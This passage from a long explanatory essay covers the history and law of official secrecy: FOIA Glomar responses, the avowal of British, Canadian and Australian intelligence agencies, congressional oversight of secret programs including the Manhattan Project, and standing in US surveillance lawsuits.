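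The texts do not prove that the CIA did anything improper, since the police had found pipe bombs near the Capitol that day and would have wanted bomb technicians. Nor would they defeat a Glomar response in Washington's federal courts. The ATF belongs to the Justice Department, so under *Frugone* it cannot make an official acknowledgment for the CIA, and under *Connell* a judge could not use its texts to question the CIA's explanation. The Second Circuit's rule would let a judge consider the texts.

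*CIA says it needs four more years*, a 2026 article in the partisan newsletter huckabeepost, reported that the CIA had told Judicial Watch it would need that long to produce its remaining records. If the report is accurate, the CIA has conceded that it has such records, which a Glomar response would have avoided, because it would not need four years to produce records it did not have. The dispute would then be about delay, since Judicial Watch would have to wait until about 2030 for the documents and would know little about them until then beyond the fact that they exist.

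### How often do agencies use it?

Nobody has a complete count of Glomar responses. Agencies have to publish FOIA statistics every year, but according to a statement on the OGIS website, they do not have to report how many Glomar responses they give. They probably count these responses among the requests they denied in full.

The best estimate of how often agencies give Glomar responses is in *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses*, published in March 2024 by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help. The group sent FOIA requests to every federal department and agency for their Glomar responses from fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Nearly 300 agencies or parts of agencies replied, and just over a third of them had given at least one. Together they reported more than 5,000, or about 1,000 a year.

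The NSA issued more than 2,700 of these responses, the Air Force's investigations office 608, the US Marshals Service 282, and the Department of Veterans Affairs 202. The NSA cited only Exemptions 1 and 3. The other agencies cited the law enforcement exemption in 79 percent of their responses and the personal privacy exemption in 66 percent, often citing both. Outside the NSA, then, Glomar responses more often concern someone's disciplinary or criminal record than espionage.

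The true total must be higher, because the count leaves out some of the agencies that use Glomar responses most. The FBI refused the request, partly on the ground that it would have to "conduct research", and several parts of the Department of Homeland Security also refused. The CIA had not answered by March 2024, almost two years after the Reporters Committee began sending its requests.

The evidence that Glomar responses are becoming more common, as critics claim, is weak. The ACLU found 608 federal court decisions containing the word "Glomar", 455 of them from the last fifteen years, and called this "exponential growth", but the number of decisions also depends on how many people sue. The Reporters Committee found that the number of responses was roughly stable from 2017 to 2021, though its figures leave out the CIA and do not go back far enough to show whether Glomar responses were less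 common in earlier decades.

### Protecting real secrets and open ones

The original case is one of the better examples for the CIA's defenders. Phillippi went back to court, and in June 1981 the D.C. Circuit ruled against her, holding that the CIA could withhold documents about its efforts to suppress the story. Newspapers had by then been describing the salvage for six years. But according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1981), the court noted that the public record was consistent both with the press reports being broadly true and with the submarine story being a cover for some other mission. In a related case that year, the court refused to assume that the CIA had "nothing left to hide".

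The press reports were broadly true. In 1992 the CIA acknowledged that it had found human remains aboard the submarine. In 2010 the National Security Archive obtained an article on the salvage from the CIA's classified in-house journal, which it had requested under FOIA after finding the title in a declassified table of contents. So the court had protected information that the press had already reported, because it took seriously a theory that turned out to be mostly wrong. But neither the judges nor Soviet intelligence could have known this in 1981, and the CIA was trying to keep the Soviets uncertain. Bennett (2024), a historian who has written a book on the episode, still wonders whether the ship was part of a larger underwater spying effort, and says that historians "cannot get to the bottom" of it.

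Critics mainly complain that agencies can use the response when there is no such uncertainty, with almost no consequences for themselves. The ACLU of D.C. calls it "a tempting opportunity for abuse", because an agency that succeeds never has to explain why it is withholding any particular document. In early 2014 the reporter Jason Leopold asked the NSA about DISHFIRE, a program for collecting text messages. The National Security Archive reported that the NSA refused in one letter to confirm or deny that the program existed, and confirmed it in another so that it could reject his request for faster processing.

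Two contradictory letters suggest that NSA officials sometimes give a Glomar response out of habit, without checking whether the secret still needs protecting, though they don't prove that the agency misuses the response in general. Judges have trouble catching this because they defer to the agency's explanation, and in Washington they cannot use most outside evidence against it. A requester who receives a Glomar response can appeal within the agency or file a broader request that is less likely to touch on a secret, and OGIS recommends both. But she has to work out what to argue without knowing whether the records exist.

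## Why did Britain, Canada and Australia admit their secret services?

Britain acknowledged its foreign intelligence service, MI6, on May 6, 1992, about four months before the United States acknowledged the NRO. MI6 was 83 years old by then. The British call this kind of acknowledgment avowal.

Different events, including a spy trial, a television documentary and a judge's recommendation, led the three governments to admit their secret services. Britain also faced pressure from a treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. American judges in Glomar cases ask whether an agency has a plausible reason for its silence, whereas judges applying the Convention ask whether the government's power to intrude on private life is based on law that the public can read.

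### MI5 and the need for a public law

MI5, officially the Security Service, works against spies and terrorists inside Britain. Its existence was never much of a secret. A law journal article, *The Security Service Act 1989*, says that MI5, unlike MI6, "dared speak its name, though very quietly". From 1952 it worked under a six-paragraph directive in which the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, told its head to defend the country against espionage, sabotage and subversion and to avoid political bias. The judge Lord Denning discussed the directive in a 1963 government report on the resignation of the Secretary of State for War, so the government had officially acknowledged MI5 by then at the latest.

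Until 1989, however, it had no statute and its functions rested on the royal prerogative, the Crown's remaining power to act without Parliament, according to a Court of Appeal judgment published by the campaign group Privacy International (2024).

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence. A government may interfere with them only "in accordance with the law" and where necessary for a purpose such as national security. In August 1984, the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to telephone tapping for the police in *Malone v. the United Kingdom*. The government had already described its procedures in a published White Paper, and the court accepted that they existed, as Home Secretary Leon Brittan told Parliament (Hansard, *Telephone Tapping*). But the court could not tell which parts of the power to tap were legal rules and which were left to the government's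 discretion.

The European Court of Human Rights required the law to be accessible, so that citizens could find out which rules applied, and precise enough for them to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree. People had to know in what circumstances the police could tap telephones, though suspects did not have to be able to predict when the police would tap theirs. Parliament responded with the Interception of Communications Act 1985. According to Barnett's *Interception of communications*, the Act made unauthorized interception a crime and gave ministers a statutory power to issue warrants.

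The 1985 Act did not give MI5 itself a legal basis. In March 1985 Cathy Massiter, a former MI5 officer, revealed on television that the agency had classified the National Council for Civil Liberties as a subversive organization under communist control. She later swore that MI5 kept files on Patricia Hewitt, the council's former general secretary, and Harriet Harman, a former legal officer there who had become a Labour member of Parliament. MI5 had recorded both women as "communist sympathisers". Massiter said there was no evidence that Harman sympathized with the Communist Party, but no other category fit. To her knowledge, MI5 had not tapped either woman's telephone, but it had kept information about them from taps on other people's telephones.

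Hewitt and Harman complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time examined complaints before they could reach the court. The British government would neither confirm nor deny their allegations, but this did not defeat the complaint in *Hewitt and Harman v. the United Kingdom* (1989). The women only had to show that Britain had practices permitting secret surveillance and that MI5 had probably compiled information on their private lives, and Massiter's sworn statement was enough to show this. By contrast, American plaintiffs who could not prove that the government had watched them have often lost.

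The European Commission of Human Rights then considered the 1952 directive. The government had published it but did not claim that it had the force of law, and the directive gave little indication of how MI5 could use its discretion. On May 9, 1989, the commission found by 13 votes to 2 that the surveillance breached Article 8 and that the women had no effective remedy in Britain. MI5 had been officially acknowledged and had a published charter for decades, but that was not enough to meet the Convention's requirements.

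The Security Service Act, passed the same year, begins, "There shall continue to be a Security Service". The law journal article calls the Act's origins "among the most intriguing questions" about it. The Hewitt and Harman complaint, which the commission had agreed to consider in May 1988, was probably one cause of the Act. The Act supplied the legal basis and the complaints tribunal that the commission would later find missing.

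Statewatch's *MI5's secret search warrants* reports that the new tribunal upheld none of the 55 complaints covered by the first annual report of the commissioner overseeing MI5, and that the commissioner, a judge, declined to publish the number of warrants. Statewatch's *European Court back MI5* reports that when Hewitt and Harman complained, the tribunal said it had no authority to rule on MI5's decision to keep records about them. They then lost a second case in Strasbourg.

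### GCHQ and the Prime spy case

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the British counterpart of the NSA. In 1976 the journalist Duncan Campbell co-wrote an article about it for the London magazine *Time Out*. Two years later the government tried him under the Official Secrets Act, along with Crispin Aubrey, another journalist, and John Berry, a former soldier in signals intelligence. The case became known as the ABC trial, after the initials of their surnames. The judge sent none of them to prison. The trial brought GCHQ more publicity, but ministers still did not say what the agency did.

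British ministers publicly acknowledged GCHQ's signals intelligence work only after a spy case. Geoffrey Prime, who had left GCHQ in 1977, was convicted in November 1982 of passing secrets to the Soviet Union. An American news broadcast about his arrest, transcribed in the CIA's *British Spy Story*, had already reported that GCHQ intercepted foreign communications and was the equivalent of the NSA. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher asked the Security Commission, an official body that investigated security breaches, to examine the case. She reported its findings to Parliament on May 12, 1983, and in the same statement listed GCHQ's functions, including "to provide signals intelligence" (Hansard, 1983). She later told Parliament that no minister had publicly referred to this function before (Hansard, 1984).

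The Petersen case had similarly brought the NSA into American newspapers in 1954. A government that prosecutes a spy in open court, or reports to Parliament on the damage he did, will find it hard not to say where he worked.

### John Major names MI6

In January 1992 Prime Minister John Major still declined to discuss the secret services, telling a member of Parliament that it was his "normal practice not to comment" (Hansard, *Secret Service*, 1992). An official commission on security had earlier recommended that governments stop pretending MI6 did not exist, but ministers rejected the idea.

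Major announced in May that MI6 existed and that Sir Colin McColl was its head. *Who's Who* listed McColl as a counsellor in the Foreign Office. TIME reported that the announcement ended a "polite pretense" about an organization people had already written volumes about.

According to the John Major Archive, Major promised a statute for MI6 and distinguished between acknowledging the service and commenting on its operations. He argued that comments on operations could endanger staff, because outsiders could learn from what a minister chose not to say. The distinction was also an answer to the slippery slope argument that American officials had made about the NRO, because an admission is easier to contain if the government announces from the start which questions it will still refuse to answer.

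Major acknowledged MI6 partly because he had made a general commitment to more open government. He also planned a statute for the service, and Parliament could hardly debate a law about a service that ministers would not name. The Convention probably encouraged him too, since MI6 lacked a statute just as MI5 had, though there is less direct evidence for this than in MI5's case. The end of the Cold War had also made it less useful to pretend that MI6 did not exist.

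The admission changed little at first. In a parliamentary motion, *Secret Intelligence Services*, Paul Flynn (1992) welcomed "minute progress to glasnost" but regretted that members could not ask where MI6 and MI5 operated in London. Fifty members signed it, though two withdrew. Hansard (1992) records that when Flynn asked Major about parliamentary scrutiny a week later, Major pointed to supervision by ministers, annual reports from the commissioners for MI5 and for interception, and tribunals for complaints, and said Parliament could debate the matter when the bill came. Statewatch's *MI6* reports that the agency's welfare officer told former staff they still had to keep silent after the avowal.

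The Intelligence Services Act 1994 gave MI6 and GCHQ a statutory basis and created a committee of parliamentarians to examine the spending, administration and policy of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. By then the government was publishing the three agencies' combined spending every year, as Major told Parliament in Hansard's *Intelligence Service*. McColl and the head of GCHQ had welcomed the bill at a press conference, where McColl refused to be photographed, The Independent reported. He wanted to reassure agents abroad that MI6 would not open its files.

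### Secret programs at avowed agencies

After 1994 all three British agencies were officially acknowledged and governed by statute, but the government kept some of their largest programs secret for another two decades. In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the special court that hears complaints against the agencies, ruled on two of these programs in *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs*.

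One program collected bulk communications data, which record who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not what they said. Ministers ordered telephone and internet companies to supply the data to GCHQ from 1998 and to MI5 from 2005. In the other program, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ used bulk personal datasets, which are large files such as passport databases and financial records, mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. A parliamentary committee revealed the use of these datasets in a report on March 12, 2015, and Privacy International sued less than three months later. The government acknowledged the communications data program on November 4, 2015, when it published a bill on surveillance powers.

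The tribunal first held that collecting the communications data was lawful under British statute. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let ministers give companies directions in the interests of national security. Parliament passed it before Britain had commercial mobile phones or the internet, but its wording was broad enough to cover the collection. Ministers could also keep a direction from Parliament if they thought disclosure would harm national security.

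The agencies also had to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain had lost an earlier case over unpublished rules. According to The Irish Times' *Liberty and Other organisations -v- the United Kingdom*, campaigners complained that the public could not find out how the government protected intercepted messages from misuse. The government replied that publishing the arrangements would reveal its methods, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the campaigners in 2008.

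In the 2016 case, the tribunal required clear rules limiting what officials could do, with their scope made public "so far as possible". People had to be able to foresee in general terms that the government might interfere with their privacy in this way. The judges allowed more detailed rules to stay "below the waterline", out of public view, as long as the public rules gave a sufficient indication of them.

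The agencies argued that anyone could have foreseen both programs, because published statutes already set out the agencies' general powers to collect information. They had won a case about hacking with a similar argument. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled then that people could foresee GCHQ's hacking before the government admitted to it, because a statute allowed GCHQ to interfere with computers and a published code covered interference with property. So the Convention does not always require official acknowledgment. But no comparable code covered the bulk data programs, and the judges thought that the public's general knowledge of interception was "a long way" from knowledge of these programs.

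The agencies' own documents also undermined their argument. In February 2010 a Cabinet Office review found it difficult to tell how much the public knew about the datasets. That October an MI5 policy paper rated MI5's bulk financial data a "HIGH corporate risk", because there was "no public expectation" that the agency held it. The judges added that the government had missed several chances to tell Parliament about the communications data, including when it introduced a major surveillance law in 2000.

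Weak supervision was a separate reason the tribunal ruled against the communications data program. Two independent commissioners had shared responsibility for overseeing the program, and neither had examined it fully. The tribunal found that supervision did not become adequate until after July 2015.

The datasets had better supervision. An independent commissioner, Sir Mark Waller, had inspected them twice a year since December 2010, and the tribunal was satisfied with his work. It still ruled that the datasets breached the Convention until March 2015, because the public had no adequate way to learn about them or the rules for their use.

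The datasets became compliant on March 12, 2015, and the communications data on November 4. The agencies did not publish their detailed rules for the datasets until November, but very similar internal rules had been in force since February, and the tribunal thought the committee's March report had described the system and its controls in enough detail. Avowal was more than a legal formality because it gave Privacy International something specific to challenge in court, even though the agencies went on holding much the same data.

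The tribunal did not require a judge to approve the collection in advance, or the agencies to notify the people affected. People whose data was in the files did not automatically have a personal claim to compensation if they had no reason to think that an agency had looked at it. The judges postponed deciding whether the programs were proportionate and complied with European Union law, and whether the agencies had adequate safeguards for sharing data with foreign partners.

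In October 2020 the European Union's Court of Justice, answering questions from the tribunal in the same litigation, ruled that EU law barred governments from making companies hand over communications data indiscriminately to security agencies. Avowing the communications data program had corrected one legal defect, but it could not make indiscriminate collection lawful under EU law. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* that a body independent of the government must authorize bulk interception from the outset.

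### Canada and the CBC documentary

In 1946, Canada put its signals intelligence agency inside the National Research Council, a civilian scientific body, and called the agency the Communications Branch. On January 9, 1974, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) exposed the branch in a documentary, *The Fifth Estate: The Espionage Establishment*. The agency, now the Communications Security Establishment, claims in its own history, *Our story*, that nobody had mentioned it in public before. But according to Lux Ex Umbra (2013), a blog about the agency, the American magazine *Ramparts* had already connected the branch with signals intelligence. The documentary's main source on the branch was Perry Fellwock, a former NSA analyst who had also been the source for *Ramparts*.

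After Members of Parliament began asking questions, the Canadian government acknowledged for the first time that the branch existed. On March 24, 1975, minister C. M. Drury told a parliamentary committee about Canada's part in an intelligence-sharing agreement with Britain and the United States, according to a Government of Canada research paper. A week later the government moved the branch to the Department of National Defence and renamed it the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). An internal article in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* attributes the move to "unwelcome publicity".

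Canada admitted in the 1970s that the agency existed, but did not formally acknowledge until 1983 that its main mission was signals intelligence. People often mistake 1983 for the year of the first admission.

*Canada's Spy Agency from the Inside* (Maclean's, 1996) still called CSE the country's "most secret and least-accountable spy service" and reported that an Ottawa directory assistance operator had no telephone listing for it. That summer, 22 years after the documentary, the government had appointed an outside commissioner to review the agency. Parliament did not give CSE a statutory basis until 2001.

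### Australia and the Hope commission

Prime Minister Robert Menzies created the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) by executive order on May 13, 1952, to collect intelligence abroad. A *Canberra Times* report quoted by Civil Liberties Australia claims that officials hid it from H. V. Evatt, then the opposition leader. Gough Whitlam reportedly received no formal notice of it until he became prime minister, and its money came from other departments' budgets. If this is accurate, ASIS was much more secret than MI6, and a politician could have campaigned to become prime minister without knowing that he would be in charge of a spy service.

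In 1972 the *Australian Financial Review* revealed details of ASIS's operations, according to the Robert Menzies Institute's *Australian Secret Intelligence Service*. In August 1974 Whitlam's government appointed a judge, Robert Hope, to lead a royal commission on all the country's intelligence agencies. ASIS was first mentioned in Parliament in 1975, according to its website.

Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser, Whitlam's successor, announced the results on October 25, 1977. In his speech, which is attached to Fraser (1978), a letter to the premier of South Australia, he described ASIS as an agency whose existence "has not hitherto officially been acknowledged". The government acknowledged it on Hope's recommendation. Fraser said that ASIS collected foreign intelligence, placed it under the foreign minister and promised to show its funding as a single line in the budget. The Americans disclosed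 less about the NRO in 1992, since they withheld its budget.

Fraser set new limits on discussion when he made the admission. He gave Hope's report on ASIS to the leader of the opposition but withheld it from the public, and said that the government would not enter "any discussion on the Service". He described the country's signals intelligence agency in general terms, then promised neither to confirm nor to deny anything further about it. Fraser argued that ASIS could keep serving the country only if its activities stayed fully secret.

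Australia took another 24 years to give ASIS a statute. An independent inspector-general began overseeing the intelligence agencies in 1987. Controversies in the early 1990s led to a new inquiry, whose public findings appear in the Commission of Inquiry into the Australian Secret Intelligence Service's *Report on the Australian Secret Intelligence Service*. Parliament acted on the inquiry in 2001 by passing the statute.

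### Did oversight come before admission?

In this table, dedicated outside oversight means a person or body outside the agency with a standing duty to review its work. It excludes temporary inquiries and ministers, who supervised all five services from the start.

| Service | Founded | Exposed in the press | Officially admitted | Put in statute | Dedicated outside oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
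| MI5 | 1909 | No single exposure | By 1963 | 1989 | 1989 |
| MI6 | 1909 | Gradually, over decades | 1992 | 1994 | 1994 |
| GCHQ | 1919, under another name | 1976 | 1983 (signals intelligence role) | 1994 | 1994 |
| CSE | 1946, under another name | 1974 | Mid-1970s (existence), 1983 (main mission) | 2001 | 1996 |
| ASIS | 1952 | 1972 | 1977 | 2001 | 1987 |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as an admission. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal wrote that the government had not formally acknowledged GCHQ's existence in 1984, although Thatcher had described its work to Parliament in 1983. The judges may have meant acknowledgment by statute.

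Outside oversight followed admission in all five cases, but not quickly. It began two years after admission for MI6, about ten for ASIS, eleven for GCHQ, about two decades for CSE and at least 26 years for MI5. Britain introduced oversight and a statute together, while Canada and Australia each set up a watchdog first and passed the statute later. Admission may have been a necessary step toward public oversight.

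Outside overseers can examine a single program before officials admit it to the public, at least when the overseers already have access to the agency that runs it. Waller inspected the British datasets for more than four years before the public learned of them, and the parliamentary committee also knew about the communications data before the government acknowledged that program.

Five services are too few for a general rule, and their histories are not independent. The three countries share intelligence and have similar legal systems, and Hope's commission visited Western Europe and North America to gather information, according to the National Archives of Australia's *Royal Commission on Intelligence and Security* (2020). Governments also tend to acknowledge a service when they are already planning to reform it, so it is hard to tell how much the admission itself achieved. The table also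 omits any service that a government still conceals, including any that outsiders may already oversee in secret.

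## Can Congress and the courts hold an unacknowledged program to account?

In Britain, a judge and a parliamentary committee examined some secret data programs before the public knew of them. American law similarly requires the executive branch to tell at least a few members of Congress about its most secret programs. The courts are in a weaker position, because judges can act only when someone sues, and people who can't prove that a program exists will struggle to prove that it affected them.

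### Who learns about a special access program

A special access program is a classified program with stricter access rules than its classification level alone requires. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out three types. Officials may admit that an acknowledged program exists, though its details stay classified. They may not reveal an unacknowledged program's existence to anyone without authorization. A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the defense secretary has exempted from the usual reports to Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Timber Wind, a project to build a nuclear-powered rocket, was once unacknowledged.

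Under section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of defense can't start a special access program until 30 days after notifying the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. He normally has to give them 14 days' notice before declassifying anything about a program, and tell them of any public announcement he plans. Section 119 also required annual reports on each program's cost and milestones, but according to a note in the Code, a 2016 law set those reports to end in December 2021.

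The secretary may leave information out of his reports if he decides that including it would harm national security. He must then give it to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all. The Defense Department's current rules also give access to each committee's staff director and one security manager, and do the same for the intelligence committees. Section 119 does not let the secretary waive the 30-day notice, so the full committees should arguably hear that a waived program is starting, even if they never learn what it does.

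Waiving a program greatly reduces the number of members who can know about it. Everyone on the defense committees, well over a hundred members, can have access to an unacknowledged program that hasn't been waived if it falls within their committee's jurisdiction. Other members need the department's approval, and if a committee leader objects, the secretary or his deputy decides. Members' personal staff can't have access.

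Other departments have their own rules. Another section of the U.S. Code lets the head of the agency that looks after nuclear weapons waive even the 30-day wait. In 2022 Congress added a section called *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*. It applies even to programs set up at the president's direction, and bars any spending on them until officials have briefed the party leaders of both chambers. There are only four of these leaders, so a president can affect how many members learn of a program by choosing which department runs it.

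Congress has tried to stop officials from narrowing access further. Since 2021, the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* has barred the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction. It is unclear how this ban fits with the secretary's power to waive reports. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), contractors need approval from the office that manages these programs before giving members of Congress any material from them.

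### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

A covert action is an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) requires the president to approve each one in a written "finding". A finding cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute. The president normally reports it to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins.

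In extraordinary circumstances, the president may report a covert action only to the leaders of the two intelligence committees and the party leaders of both chambers, known as the Gang of Eight. He can also delay notice until after the action has begun, if he then informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay.

In 2010 Congress made it harder to keep a finding within the Gang of Eight. Every 180 days, the president must either share it with both full committees or explain in writing why he still can't. Meanwhile, the other committee members must be told that the finding exists and given a general description of it. That makes it a shallow secret for them rather than a deep one, so they can at least press their chairman about it.

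Collecting intelligence doesn't count as covert action, and developing a weapon at home generally wouldn't either. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the president has a broader duty to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities but doesn't need their approval to start one.

### What a briefed member can do

A member of Congress who knows about a secret program can question officials, object privately to the president and try to cut the program's funding. Cutting funding is the strongest of these powers, because intelligence agencies may not spend money on an activity that Congress has refused to fund. But one member can't deny funding alone, and if the program is waived, most of the colleagues whose votes she needs don't know what it is.

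A member of Congress who is briefed on a secret program will struggle to evaluate it. In July 2003, after a briefing on secret surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff or outside counsel, so he felt unable to evaluate the activities, let alone endorse them. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope and released it more than two years later, after the press had exposed part of the program.

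Members of Congress can't freely discuss in public what they learn in secret briefings, mainly because colleagues may discipline a member who reveals a secret, and the member may lose access to future briefings. Criminal law is less of an obstacle because the Constitution protects what members say in legislative proceedings. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Senate also has a procedure for publishing classified information over the president's objection, but using it requires a majority willing to confront him.

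### How the Manhattan Project got its money

In October 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, his chief science adviser, to press ahead with research on an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project became one of the most expensive programs of the war. None of today's reporting laws existed, so Roosevelt's officials could decide what to tell Congress.

The War Department told Congress very little about the Manhattan Project. The main record of how it did this is *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), a memo to War Secretary Henry Stimson from his deputy, Robert Patterson. Patterson explained that the money came from Army Corps of Engineers funds and from an account he supervised called "Expediting Production". He and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had mentioned the project to a House appropriations subcommittee in general terms, in closed, off-the-record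 sessions.

By 1944 officials feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, and taking money from other accounts was no longer enough. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how they asked congressional leaders for $800 million and for help preventing any debate about it. In February, Stimson, Marshall and Bush met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House. In June, Stimson and Bush met four senators: the two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and two who dealt with military spending, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going.

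These seven men approved the money although they had little basis for judging the request. Rayburn had never heard of Bush, and Thomas later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission". Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found no one questioning the "expediting production" line.

Other members became suspicious because the project was too large to hide. Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, led a committee investigating waste in the war effort. In 1943 he asked about one of the sites, and Stimson persuaded him to leave it alone. His committee later decided to visit the plant near Pasco, Washington, that made plutonium for the bomb, but the War Department refused to allow it. Officials told Truman the project's purpose only after he became president in April 1945, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*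 (2018).

Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. He sat on the subcommittee that handled military spending and liked to inspect Army sites at his own expense. In early 1944 he wanted to check rumors of waste at the project himself, but Patterson talked him out of it. A year later, the project employed about 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion, and Patterson was reporting "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress.

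On February 24, 1945, Patterson met Engel and two other Republicans who dealt with appropriations, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that the project was the War Department's most secret and most important, and that he didn't know its nature. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what public money was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. A spending measure was due on the House floor four days later, so Engel could have caused trouble. Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel a rough cost breakdown for land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Patterson recommended this to Stimson because he thought it would satisfy Engel for the time being.

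Engel eventually got a tour of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that the visiting congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson warns that Groves is not always a reliable source.

Engel's persistence shows that control over money gives even members of Congress without clearance some leverage. But Engel didn't know about the bomb, so he could use that leverage only to ask about costs. Congress never openly debated whether to build an atomic bomb, or whether and how to use one, before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

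### What the Soviet Union knew, and what the public learned

While Patterson was keeping Engel away, Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project. Britain had sent scientists to every Manhattan Project facility, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from August 1944 and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, also passed them information. When Truman hinted to Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design.

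In early 1945, Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than nearly any member of Congress. The secrecy may still have been useful, because Germany and Japan seem to have learned little. But the project's serious leaks came from people who worked on it, and there is no good evidence that any came from the seven members of Congress Stimson had told. Rayburn did once catch one of the seven talking to a reporter, who had apparently heard the secret. Rayburn appealed to the reporter as a good American not to write about it, and the reporter complied.

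Truman publicly acknowledged the bomb on August 6, 1945, the day of the attack on Hiroshima. Less than a week later, the government published a technical history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, now known as the Smyth Report. It explained the physics, the organization of the project and the methods for producing uranium and plutonium, but not how to build a bomb. Groves wanted the report partly to set a boundary between what scientists could discuss and what had to stay secret.

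Secrecy had also damaged the evidence of what had happened. Smyth noted in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that wartime records often left out plutonium, and even the bomb itself, for security reasons. Still, people outside the government now knew enough to argue about what should happen next. Scientists lobbied openly against a bill they thought would give the military too much control. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission and set up a joint committee of both chambers to oversee it.

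### Suing over surveillance

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means she must show that the conduct she complains of has injured her or is about to. Secret surveillance makes this very difficult because its targets aren't supposed to know about it.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) concerned a public 2008 law that let the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Amnesty and a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights workers argued that they regularly spoke to people the government was likely to target, and that some of them now had to fly abroad for conversations they used to have by telephone. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing to sue. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that their fears rested on a chain of guesses: that the government would target their contacts, use this law to do so, get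 a secret court's approval, succeed in the interception, and pick up their own conversations. He added that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid surveillance they had not shown to be imminent.

At the hearing, the justices had discussed whether the government could tell a judge privately whether it was monitoring the challengers. Alito rejected the idea because the judge's decision on standing would give the answer away, and a terrorist could then learn whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit. The same reasoning supports Glomar responses. It makes sense for an individual target but is much weaker when the government collects everyone's records.

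The Justice Department had assured the court that prosecutors would notify criminal defendants if they used evidence obtained under the law, so someone would eventually be able to challenge the law. But prosecutors had not been notifying defendants whose cases relied on evidence derived from the surveillance. They first did so in October 2013, eight months after the ruling.

### Telephone records before and after confirmation

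The NSA had been collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans since 2001. The records listed which numbers people called, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 the government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain records "relevant" to an authorized terrorism investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only from the government, renewed the orders authorizing the collection every few months. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, the court did not explain in a written opinion until August 2013 why section 215 allowed the collection.

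*USA Today* had described the program in May 2006. Customers of AT&T, including the writer Studs Terkel, sued the company in Chicago. The government neither confirmed nor denied that AT&T had handed over records, and invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. That July, a judge dismissed the suit because, without that evidence, the customers could not show that AT&T had given the NSA their records. The judge did not accept press reports in place of an admission by the government or the company.

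Members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about the program, and some objected. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but he couldn't describe the interpretation. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was false but couldn't correct it in public without revealing classified information.

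On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden. The order required Verizon Business Network Services to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls. The next day, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, declassified some facts about the program and confirmed that it existed. The ACLU, a customer of the Verizon subsidiary, sued five days later.

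In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit held that the ACLU had standing because, unlike Amnesty, it didn't have to guess whether the government had collected its records. The judges ruled that the program exceeded section 215, because all the telephone records in the country could not be "relevant" to an investigation in any ordinary sense. They did not decide whether it also violated the Constitution.

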